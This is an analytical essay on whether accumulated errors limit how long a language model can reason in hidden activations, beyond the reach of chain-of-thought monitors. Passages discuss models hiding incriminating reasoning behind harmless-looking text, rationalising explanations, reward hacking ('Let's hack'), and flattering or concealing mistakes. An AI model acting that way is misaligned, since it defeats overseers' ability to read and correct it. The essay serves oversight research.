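# Do accumulating errors limit how long a neural network can plan without being noticed?

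## How a language model computes, and what a hidden plan would be

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It takes in a passage, outputs one more word or piece of a word, and then runs again on the longer passage. The numbers it computes between input and output are called its *activations*. Users never see them, and researchers can decode only parts of them. This matters for safety because a model might work through a plan in its activations, and a person reading its text would see the outcome but not the plan. Accumulating errors might limit how long such a plan can be. If every internal step loses or corrupts a little of the plan, long hidden plans should fail without anyone intervening. To judge whether this happens, we need to know what an internal step is and where its result goes.

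### One token through a transformer

Nearly all leading language models are *transformers*, a design from 2017. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that may hold 100,000 entries. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers called an *embedding*. This list has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It then passes through a stack of layers, such as the 96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

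Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave a description of this process that later accounts follow. Each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions in the text: it reads from the lists at earlier tokens and writes into the list at the current one. A block of neurons then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the list. Both add to it, so the list is a running total, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. A recent textbook-style treatment, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), gives the rule as

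$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the total after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes from the total so far. After the last layer, the total is the embedding plus the contributions of all the layers. What one layer adds stays in the sum until another layer subtracts it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do exactly that, clearing out what earlier layers wrote.

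After the last layer, the model converts the total at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampling routine uses them to pick a token. One run from input to that pick is a *forward pass*. The next pass runs on the text with the new token added.

### A route found in one pass

Suppose a user gives a model this list of one-way roads: Alder to Birch, Alder to Cedar, Alder to Elm, Birch to Fern, Cedar to Gorse, Cedar to Hazel, Hazel to Maple, Elm to Oak. The user then asks which road to take out of Alder to reach Maple, and the model must answer with a single word.

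Working backward from Maple is better than working forward from Alder, because three roads leave Alder and any of them could be right, while only one road leads into each later town on the route. The road into Maple comes from Hazel, the road into Hazel comes from Cedar, and the road into Cedar comes from Alder, so the answer is Cedar. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the general point that, on maps of this shape, finding the way forward requires first finding the way back and then reversing it. The three look-ups are *dependent steps*, because the search for the road into Hazel, for example, cannot start until the previous search has found Hazel.

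Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small transformer on this kind of puzzle and then took it apart. It had six layers and 1.2 million parameters, and it learned from 150,000 random maps with 16 junctions each. In the first layer, attention copies the origin of each road to the position of its destination, so that the position for "Hazel" in "Cedar to Hazel" now carries both names. The network also copies the goal into the last position, where the answer will come out. From the second layer on, attention looks for the road that ends at the town it has just reached and copies over that road's origin, one road per layer. On the map above, the procedure would run like this:

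| Layer | What it adds at the last position | What the next layer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maple, the goal | finds the road that ends in Maple |
| 2 | Hazel | finds the road that ends in Hazel |
| 3 | Cedar | finds the road that ends in Cedar |
| 4 | Alder, the starting town | stops climbing; Cedar, found just before, is the answer |

The middle column is the *latent state*, the part of the activations that carries intermediate results from one step to the next. "Hazel" has to be there after layer 2, in a form that layer 3 can use, and "Cedar" has to still be there after "Alder" is added. If layer 2 produced "Fern" by mistake, the later steps would look normal, with layer 3 finding Birch and layer 4 finding Alder, but the network would output the wrong road.

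The evidence that the network works this way is fairly strong. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of a layer's attention with its output on a different map. Both maps contained the town that the layer was supposed to have found. If the layer carries only that town, the swap should do no harm, and it did almost none for routes of up to five roads. Six layers allow five roads because the first layer is used for preparation. For longer routes, the network also searched from other towns in parallel, stored the pieces at the positions of tokens it no longer needed, such as commas, and joined them at the end. Scrambling the stored pieces made no difference for routes of up to four roads but clearly hurt performance on routes of more than five.

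A network trained only on road puzzles is very different from a commercial model, and Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether large models do the same. But short chains of this kind do occur in large models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model completed it with "Austin" in two steps, first representing "Texas" in its activations, although that word appears nowhere in the prompt. The researchers' method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it can show that such chains exist but not how common they are.

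### Why written reasoning is a bottleneck

In the table, results move only from lower layers to higher ones. This holds in the next forward pass too. Attention gives later tokens access to the activations at earlier ones, but each layer can read only what earlier positions held at the level just below it. A result that first appears at layer 60 is therefore available to layer 61 and above, at this token and all later ones, but never to layer 5.

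Information can return from the top of the stack to the bottom only through the token, which the model outputs at the top and reads in again at the bottom. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) calculate in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that one token from a vocabulary $V$ carries at most $\log_2 |V|$ bits (about 17 for 100,000 entries), while the running total consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. If the model computes a result too high in the stack for the steps that need it, it has to compute the result again lower down or fail. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and others on two-step questions like the one about Dallas, in which models sometimes found the intermediate answer too high up to finish the second step. When the experimenters copied the late result back to an earlier layer, the models correctly answered up to 66%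 of the questions they had failed.

So a six-layer network can still follow a route of fifty roads if it is allowed to write as it goes. If it writes "Hazel", the word enters the first layer as an ordinary token, and the network can use all six layers again to continue from there. The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is called its *chain of thought* (CoT). *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) describes it as a scratchpad on which the model keeps track in English. Today's reasoning models are trained specifically to use it at length.

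The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) applies this to oversight. It argues that any long enough series of dependent steps in a transformer must pass through the chain of thought, because the text is the only working memory that reaches the lower layers. People can usually read that text, because models first learn to use words by imitating human writing. An overseer can therefore use a second, automated system to read the chain of thought and flag suspicious passages. Such systems have already caught models writing "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) later made the argument measurable by defining opaque serial depth as the longest chain of operations a model can perform between two readable points.

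The bottleneck argument covers only tasks on which a model *needs* to write out its reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues distinguish from tasks on which it merely tends to. Even when the model needs to write, the bottleneck guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, so the model could write harmless-looking text and work out the incriminating part elsewhere. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the worst harms require much reasoning.

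The bottleneck also depends on the model's design. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists changes that widen or remove it: running the layers several times before each token, feeding the final activations back into the first layer, or storing activations in a memory for later use. Companies do not always disclose which designs they use. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra seems to do less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that it looks able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". Redwood considers the cause unclear but says the public evidence is consistent with a change of architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that some architectural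 changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as do better base models. Some models now in use may therefore not be ordinary transformers.

### What counts as a hidden plan

A *hidden plan* is a sequence of dependent steps towards a goal that a model works out in its activations but does not write in its readable text. The route to Maple is a hidden plan when the model answers "Cedar" straight away, because the route's three steps must happen in order and only the answer appears in the text.

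A related term is latent planning, which *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses for internal representations of future output that shape the text but can't be seen from behaviour alone. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for it. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, and it must also shape the words that come before. Their simplest case is a sentence about someone who handles financial records. The larger models they tested represent "accountant" early enough to write "an" instead of "a", which meets both conditions even though the planned word comes immediately afterwards. In rhyming couplets, a model could choose the last word first and build the line towards it, but the models they tested, from the Qwen-3 family with up to 14 billion parameters, seldom planned far ahead. A hidden plan in the sense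 used here requires more than representing a distant word, because it must include a chain in which each result feeds the next.

People easily take three other things for hidden plans, and a limit from accumulating errors would treat each of them differently.

A model can give a memorised answer without a chain of steps. If the advice to take the Cedar road to Maple had appeared often enough in the training text, the model could produce "Cedar" in one look-up, without using "Hazel". To test whether a model is using a chain, researchers alter the supposed intermediate step. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California" in the activations, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the intermediate step. They also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which means that one answer can be partly memorised and partly worked out. Memorised answers are little help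 on unfamiliar problems, yet the network of Brinkmann and colleagues solved 99.7% of 15,000 maps it had never seen, after training on a tiny share of all possible maps.

A fixed disposition is a tendency that training has left in the model's weights. For example, a driver who takes the middle road out of every town will leave Alder for Cedar, and anyone who knows the habit can predict it. Hanna and Ameisen warn against inferring a plan from predictable behavior, since a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is entirely predictable but plans nothing. When a route is too long for the road network, it can fall back on a crude rule of this sort, which is to prefer towns with onward roads over dead ends. A tendency to flatter users or cover up mistakes could work in the same way. It would arise anew from the same weights in every forward pass, so errors would not accumulate and a limit based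 on accumulating errors would not affect it.

Written reasoning can also misstate its purpose. *What's the plan?* (2026) recalls experiments by Turpin and others in which models, nudged towards a wrong answer, wrote explanations that rationalised it. The suggested answer must have influenced the model before the explanation began, so something was hidden, though it may have been very short. Suppose instead that a model writes out the whole route, Maple, Hazel, Cedar, but gives a false reason for going to Maple. Every step is visible and only the aim is hidden. The text stores this plan, so the plan can be as long as the text allows, and losses inside the activations don't limit its length.

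The remaining case is a chain that has to be stored in the running total, which may not be a good place to keep it. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that a feature from layer 3 is still present in the sum at layer 30, but the network can no longer pick it out individually, and the feature has to survive every addition in between. Space is also short. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the total outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. Does this storage lose so much at each step that long hidden plans fail? If it does in today's models, would it also do so in later ones?

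## The argument that errors cap the length of hidden plans

Anyone who answers yes to both questions is committed to an argument with five premises. No published source seems to state it whole. Its parts come from separate debates about oversight, model design and the reliability of long tasks. Assembled, they run as follows:

1. A harmful plan that overseers miss must run through many dependent steps in the model's activations.
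2. Each step corrupts the latent state with some probability.
3. Nothing inside the network restores a corrupted state.
4. The chance of finishing a plan therefore falls geometrically with its length, because every added step multiplies it by the same factor below one.
5. Neither larger models nor better training changes this enough to matter.

If all five hold, overseers get a safety limit for free.

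The first premise links computation to safety. If a model can do serious harm from a memorised answer or a fixed disposition, the other four premises could be true without protecting anyone. The fourth follows arithmetically from the second and third. The fifth is needed because the fourth doesn't set a specific limit, since a plan of any length can succeed if errors are rare enough.

### The arithmetic

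Let $p$ be the probability that a step corrupts the state, and $n$ the number of steps. The plan succeeds only if every step does, so

$$P(\text{finish}) = (1-p)^n$$

Setting this to one half and solving for $n$ gives $\ln(1/2)/\ln(1-p)$, which is close to $0.69/p$ when $p$ is small.

| Errors per step | Steps that half of all plans survive | Steps that nine in ten plans survive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 1 |
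| 1% | 69 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 105 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

With a 1% error rate per step, the three-step route to Maple would be correct 97% of the time. Cutting the error rate tenfold allows plans about ten times as long, so the formula gives a cap only if we know $p$ and have reason to think it won't change.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, occur at a constant rate and are unrecoverable. Independence means that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. A constant rate means that a mistake is as likely at step 50 as at step 1. An error is unrecoverable if no later layer corrects it, so if layer 2 produces "Fern" instead of "Hazel", the network never restores "Hazel".

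The limit depends heavily on the last assumption. If later layers catch and repair nine out of ten errors, an error rate of 1% per step behaves like one of 0.1%, and half of all plans survive 693 steps instead of 69. The repairing layers would make mistakes too, but unreliable parts can still correct one another if each part's error rate is below a level called the noise threshold.

### Tokens as relays

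In the AI safety literature, the closest argument to premises 2 to 4 comes from online debates about *neuralese*. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a survey from the research group Aether, defines neuralese as "reasoning in long opaque chains of recurrence". Such a model would feed its vectors directly into the next forward pass, with no token in between. Some people expect AI companies to move to such designs because a token carries so little information. The argument against the move is that this limit on information is useful.

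The argument compares a language model to a telephone line. On an old analogue line, each relay amplified the noise along with the signal, so the noise grew with distance. A digital relay decides which of a few permitted symbols it has received and sends out a fresh copy. In a language model, the permitted symbols would be tokens. The vector at the final layer is always slightly off, but once the model has output "Hazel", the next pass reads exactly "Hazel" and the small errors are gone. A large error produces the wrong token, but this is a definite mistake at a definite place, so the model can go back to it and try another branch. In a vector with thousands of entries, by contrast, the model has no obvious way to separate the error from the message.

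Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) formalize the same idea in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They call an error "sub-decisional" if it is too small to change which token gets the highest score. If the model always outputs the highest-scoring token, such errors cannot change the written chain, however long it is. This guarantee does not cover errors large enough to produce a wrong token. When vectors are passed on directly, even small errors are not removed at each step, and Zou and colleagues also prove a theorem about how these errors compound.

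*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on theorem proving with language models, includes a small test of how well several versions of one model pass intermediate results from step to step. Each version had the same number of training steps. When the model fed its raw vectors back, later steps could read the result only 1% to 6% of the time beyond two hops. One version that converted the results into discrete key tokens reached 100% at every depth. This fits the relay argument, but it is weak evidence that errors *accumulate*, because another continuous design averaged about 2.5% over all depths, including short chains. A network that does this badly on short chains has probably never learned to read its own intermediate results, in which case there is no working signal for noise to degrade.

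A commenter in the online debate asked why errors should build up over many passes but not within one long pass. A forward pass is also a series of operations on continuous numbers, with no token between layer 1 and layer 96. The proponent of the relay argument replied that noise has too little time to grow within one pass, but did not know where the cut-off lies and said three passes without tokens might still be mostly fine.

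In an ordinary transformer, results move only upward through the layers until the model emits a token, so an activation at layer 40 carries the noise of at most 40 layers, no matter how many tokens the model has written. The relay argument, as its proponent defends it, therefore puts no cap on what an ordinary transformer does within its own depth. It applies to models that carry results forward without emitting a token. Even there, it shows only that long chains need some kind of relay, and a network might learn to provide one by rounding off its own vectors without writing anything. *13 Arguments* allows for this when it considers that recurrent networks might have to learn such bottlenecks themselves.

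The relay argument is also about capability. Its conclusion is that neuralese models would reason worse over long chains, so building them may not be worthwhile. This supports a conclusion about safety only if the plans overseers fear are long and a model that can't carry them in vectors will either write them down or give them up. In the discussion below *13 Arguments*, someone reaches the same reassuring conclusion without mentioning errors, by applying the bottleneck argument to reasoning about how to subvert safety measures.

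### The formula's record on written work

Nobody can yet count the steps of long hidden plans directly, but the same formula has been applied to work that models do in the open. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used it to argue that language models that write one token at a time are "doomed". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides gave the probability of a correct answer of length $n$ as $(1-e)^n$, "assuming independence of errors", where $e$ is the chance that a token leaves the set of correct answers. On this view, training can make $e$ smaller, but the probability still falls exponentially with length.

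Critics soon replied that a model can write down a wrong answer and then correct it, in which case the chance of ending up wrong rises and then falls. Miranda (2026) notes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, but that researchers need to test whether errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable, especially when a separate program checks the output.

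The best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities by having people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software. A model's *time horizon* is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did. An agent would then have a half-life, so if it had an even chance of completing a one-hour task, it would have one chance in four of completing a two-hour task. Its 80% horizon should also be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the fit as a hint that agents recovered poorly from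 their mistakes.

He has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve. If $T$ is the 50% horizon, the curve amounts to a success rate of

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

on tasks of length $t$. With $k = 1$ this is the constant-risk formula. With $k$ below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The difference is large for tasks far from the 50% horizon:

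| | $k$ | Success on tasks one eighth as long as the horizon | Success on tasks eight times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 1 | 92% | 0.4% |
| AI agents | about 0.6 | 82% | 9% |
| Humans | about 0.37 | 73% | 22% |

The human row matches the data that had puzzled Ord earlier, in which people succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord warns that the extremes of these curves are very uncertain and that another curve fits slightly better. Still, simple compounding greatly underestimates success on long tasks.

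The risk of failure can fall as a task goes on even if agents never recover from their errors. If some tasks are much harder per minute than others, the hard ones fail early and the easy ones make up most of what survives, so the average risk drops. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has figures that point this way. METR runs each task six times. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a coin toss, all six would come out the same on about 3% of tasks, not two thirds. Failure depended mostly on the task and much less on bad luck along the way. If the same were true of hidden plans, a model would complete some long ones every time and others never, so its average success rate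 would be a poor guide to the danger.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions more directly, using a task with a known number of steps. Each model had a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This requires no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the accuracy of even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

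The risk of error per step rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct history, the largest models stayed close to perfect for 100 turns. The more errors the researchers planted, the worse the next answers became, apparently because a model trained to continue text also continues a record of mistakes. Larger models were also affected, but Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The errors were therefore not independent, and whether they did lasting damage depended on how the model worked.

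Models could also complete far more steps in one turn when they reasoned in writing. GPT-5 could then add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one error in ten thousand steps.

Meanwhile the horizons kept growing. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, though the range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and found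 that progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, while models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgment. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The horizons come mostly from well-defined tasks with checkable answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on real work inside two companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a serious objection to using the horizons to forecast what AI can do in an office. It gives less support to the idea of a fixed cap, because on METR's tasks the horizon rose from 59 minutes for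 Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, roughly a year later. If the constant-risk formula were right, the risk per minute must have fallen about twelvefold.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the method, attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes. Greater reliability lowers $p$, and adapting to mistakes makes errors recoverable, which the formula rules out. The evidence from visible work therefore counts against the equivalents of both premise 3 and premise 5. A defender of the argument can answer that visible work has help which a hidden plan lacks, such as tokens that reset small errors, error messages, and a draft to reread. This is a fair answer, and it leaves premise 3 open for activations, but a defender who gives it can no longer claim that compounding alone settles whether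 errors limit the length of hidden plans.

### Three limits that look alike

Errors are only one possible reason a model fails at long hidden plans. An *error limit* is a maximum plan length set by mistakes that build up over steps. A *depth limit* is set by how many operations the architecture can run in sequence. A *learning limit* is set by what the model learns in training, regardless of what its architecture could execute.

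If accumulating errors limit hidden plans, success should decline smoothly as plans get longer, without a sudden collapse at a particular length. A forward pass is nearly deterministic, so the same prompt will tend to fail in the same way each time. Results should instead vary between similar problems or between rewordings of one problem. Correcting the latent state halfway through should let the plan succeed.

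A depth limit causes a more abrupt drop in accuracy. The model does well up to some plan length and then falls towards guessing, and adding layers shifts that length. A cleaner latent state would not help, because there are no layers left to use it. Models could answer some two-step questions only after Biran and others moved a result from a late layer to an earlier one, which is a sign of this limit. Working in parallel can make the drop less abrupt, as when the road network of Brinkmann and colleagues searched from several towns at once.

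A learning limit can fall almost anywhere, often just past the lengths that occurred in training. We can recognize one when the same architecture does better after different training. Zou and colleagues cite the example of Coconut, a method that teaches a model to reason in vectors by replacing its written steps a few at a time. The model scored 99.8% on a test of logical deduction when trained this way, but only 52.4% when it had to learn the vectors without the gradual schedule.

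Whether errors or layers limit a plan first depends on the error rate and the number of layers. The road network failed on 0.3% of new maps. Even if every failure came from a corrupted step and every map took only one step, half of its plans would get through 231 steps without an error, but its layers have room for only five in a row. *13 Arguments* mentions a much deeper model, Qwen3-235B, with 94 layers. If each layer carried out one step, a 94-step plan would finish 39% of the time at an error rate of 1% per step, and 91% of the time at 0.1%. In an ordinary transformer, errors set the limit only if they are fairly common. Otherwise the layers run out first, and a company can change that limit by building a different model.

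Sinha and colleagues' experiments with running totals show how hard it can be to tell whether errors, depth or training limits a network. Without written reasoning, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn. An error rate of about 4% per step would produce that result. So would having too few layers, if the models add the numbers one by one. But Sinha and colleagues point out that a network could in theory do several additions at once, so perhaps training never taught the models this shorter method. To find out, an experimenter would have to correct the subtotals inside the network, add layers, or train the same network on longer sums, and see which change lets it reliably add seven numbers.

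## Reliable computation from unreliable gates

Premise 3 is that nothing inside a network restores a corrupted state, and premise 4 is that long plans therefore fail. Only experiments can show whether trained networks restore their own states. But for simpler machines, made of logic gates that sometimes give the wrong output, mathematicians have proved when errors limit the length of a computation and when they don't. This work began with von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given at the California Institute of Technology in 1952 and published in 1956.

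A *logic gate* takes in a few bits, each 0 or 1, and outputs one bit according to a fixed rule. A *noisy gate* follows its rule but outputs the opposite bit with a fixed probability $e$. In the basic model, each gate fails independently of the others, and a failure lasts only one operation. We can take $e$ to be below one half, because a gate that is wrong more often than that can be used as a gate for the opposite rule. Von Neumann called his gates neurons, though he said they resembled animal neurons only superficially. He asked whether a machine built entirely from such gates can carry out any computation with a small chance of a wrong result.

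### A chain of copies

The simplest computation is to pass a bit along unchanged. Suppose each gate in a chain copies the bit it receives, and let $r_s$ be the probability that the bit is still right after $s$ gates. It is right after the next gate if it was right and the gate worked, or if it was wrong and the gate failed:

$$r_{s+1} = (1-e)\,r_s + e\,(1-r_s)$$

If the bit starts out right, the probability that it is wrong after $s$ gates works out as

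$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-(1-2e)^s\right)$$

If each gate has a 1% chance of flipping the bit, the bit is right 57% of the time after 100 gates, which is not much better than a coin toss. The compounding formula behind premise 4 gives a lower figure, 37%, because it counts only the cases where no gate failed, and a second flip undoes the first. Von Neumann stressed that the main problem with such a chain is irrelevance rather than error, meaning that its output gradually stops depending on its input.

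Errors accumulate faster when gates combine several inputs. If three input bits are each wrong with probability $a$ and the output depends on all of them, the output can be wrong with probability up to $e + 3a$. Each operation therefore adds to the errors from earlier ones. Von Neumann concluded in 1952 that accuracy would in general be impractical or impossible to obtain in a machine of great serial depth, meaning one with many operations in a row. This is premise 4, and he then described an exception to it.

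### Majority voting

The exception arises when several inputs should all carry the same bit. Run the same computation on three identical machines and feed their outputs into a *majority gate*, which outputs whichever value occurs at least twice. If each machine is wrong with probability $a$, independently of the others, the vote goes wrong when exactly two of them are wrong, which has probability $3a^2(1-a)$, or when all three are, which has probability $a^3$. Together this makes $3a^2 - 2a^3$. The majority gate is noisy too. Its output is wrong if the vote is wrong and the gate works, or if the vote is right and the gate fails, so the new error probability is

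$$m(a) = e + (1-2e)(3a^2 - 2a^3)$$

We can treat the whole arrangement as one machine, build it three times, take another vote, and so on. The table compares this with the chain of copies, starting from a correct bit each time.

| Gates in a row | Wrong after copying, $e$ = 1% | Wrong after voting, $e$ = 1% | Wrong after voting, $e$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.00% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.03% | 26.2% |
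| 5 | 4.8% | 1.03% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.03% | 42.1% |
| 20 | 16.6% | 1.03% | 47.4% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 1.03% | 50.0% |

At a gate error rate of 1%, voting holds the error at about 1.03% however long the sequence is. The last gate contributes 1 percentage point of this, and the remaining 0.03 comes from votes in which two inputs were wrong. Voting also reduces existing errors. If the first three inputs are each wrong 10% of the time, the error falls to 3.7% after one vote, 1.4% after two and 1.06% after three. At a gate error rate of 20%, voting fails and the error drifts towards 50%.

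The dividing line is at one sixth, and we can see why by looking at inputs that are barely better than coin tosses. Say each is wrong with probability $\tfrac12 - d$, where $d$ is small. A perfect vote among three such inputs widens the margin from $d$ to about $\tfrac32 d$. The noise of the majority gate then shrinks it by a factor of $1-2e$. So each round of voting multiplies the margin by

$$\tfrac{3}{2}(1-2e)$$

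This is more than 1 only if $e$ is below $1/6$, or about 16.7%. Below that level, the margin grows until it reaches a stable value. Above it, the margin shrinks toward zero, no matter how many rounds of voting the designer adds.

So far the gates only preserve a bit. To compute something, the machine also needs gates whose inputs carry different bits, and there the errors add up as before. Von Neumann therefore followed each computing step with votes that bring the error back down. With one round of voting per step, this works if each gate fails less than 0.73% of the time. At that limit, each result is wrong 6% of the time. For results to be wrong only 2% of the time, each gate may fail at most 0.41% of the time.

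This proved that errors need not accumulate, but the construction is unusable in practice. Every vote needs three copies of everything before it, so each additional step triples the size of the machine. Von Neumann calculated that a computation 160 steps deep would need about $2 \times 10^{76}$ gates, which he estimated to be somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

### Bundles of wires

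His second construction avoids the tripling by making copies once and keeping them. It replaces every wire with a bundle of $N$ wires that should all carry the same bit. The bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, as a 0 if at most 7% do, and as a malfunction otherwise. The construction also replaces each gate with $N$ gates side by side, each taking one wire from every input bundle.

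An operation on bundles spreads errors. If 3% of the wires are wrong in each of two input bundles, up to about 6% can be wrong in the output bundle, and a few more operations would push it into the forbidden zone. So after every operation, the bundle passes through what von Neumann called a restoring organ, which shuffles the wires and feeds them in small groups into another set of gates. In the simplest version, these gates take majority votes. If 21% of the wires going in are wrong, fewer than 12% of the wires coming out are wrong, not counting any new errors that the voting gates make. This keeps the share of wrong wires small even though individual wires keep going wrong.

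With a bundle, the final answer can also be more reliable than any of the parts, because it doesn't come from a single last gate. On a single wire, the answer is wrong at least as often as the gate that produces it fails.

Von Neumann found that gates with two inputs must fail less than 1.07% of the time for bigger bundles to make the malfunctions go away. He then calculated how often a bundle malfunctions when each gate fails 0.5% of the time. The last column below applies the compounding formula to his results, counting every malfunction as fatal.

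| Wires per bundle | Chance of malfunction per operation | Operations that half of all computations survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.5% | 138 |
| 1,000 | about 3% | 23 |
| 5,000 | about 6 in a million | about 110,000 |
| 10,000 | about 3 in ten billion | about 2.4 billion |
| 20,000 | about 1 in $10^{18}$ | about $7 \times 10^{17}$ |

A bundle of 1,000 wires does worse than a single gate, because in a small bundle chance fluctuations often push the share of wrong wires past 7%. Beyond that size, every 1,200 or so additional wires make a malfunction ten times rarer. With correction, the same gates can therefore run a computation ten times as long if each bundle has about 1,200 more wires, whereas without correction the gates would have to be ten times as good.

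The chance of success still falls geometrically with length, as stated in premise 4, but the designer can make it fall as slowly as needed. One of von Neumann's examples was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run for eight hours between errors. It needed bundles of 14,000 wires, and 25% more wires made it 1,600 times as reliable. He considered bundles that large impractical with the technology of 1952, though not unreasonable for a nervous system.

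### How noisy the gates may be

Von Neumann wrote that his figure of 0.73% had no absolute significance, and later researchers looked for the true threshold. Most of their results are about *formulas*, in which each gate's output goes to exactly one other gate, so the gates form a tree. A formula that needs a result in three places has to compute it three times. Formulas are easier to analyse because separate branches share no gates and so have independent errors. In a *circuit*, one output can feed many gates. Neural networks resemble circuits in this respect, because many later neurons receive the same activation.

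Hajek and Weller (1991) settled the case of formulas whose gates have three inputs in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*. They also report an earlier result by Nicholas Pippenger, which gave a lower figure under weaker assumptions. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in a paper with the same title, dealt with NAND gates, which have two inputs and output 0 only if both are 1. Any logical function can be built from NAND gates alone.

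| Error rate per gate | Source | What the result assumes |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.73% | von Neumann | majority gates with three inputs, one round of voting after each step |
| below 8.4% | Pippenger | gates with three inputs; counts on no lucky cancelling of errors, so gates may also be better than the stated rate |
| below 16.7% (exactly 1/6) | Hajek and Weller | formulas of any gates with three inputs, all failing at precisely the same known rate |
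| below 8.9% | Evans and Pippenger | formulas of NAND gates with two inputs, all failing at precisely the same known rate |

The last two figures are exact thresholds. A designer can build a reliable formula for any function when the error rate is below them, but not when it is above. Hajek and Weller's impossibility proof starts from the fact that a formula whose gates have three inputs branches at most threefold at each stage, so only a limited number of inputs can enter close to the output. If a function depends on enough inputs, at least one of them must enter many stages away. When all the other inputs are fixed so that the answer depends on this one alone, the formula has to carry a single bit through many noisy gates. Hajek and Weller prove that when $e$ is $1/6$ or more, no gate with three inputs does this better than a majority gate, and we have seen that majority gates lose the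 bit at that level.

Unger (2007) proved in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* that formulas mixing different types of two-input gates tolerate no more noise than formulas made only of NAND gates. He conjectured that the same threshold holds for circuits.

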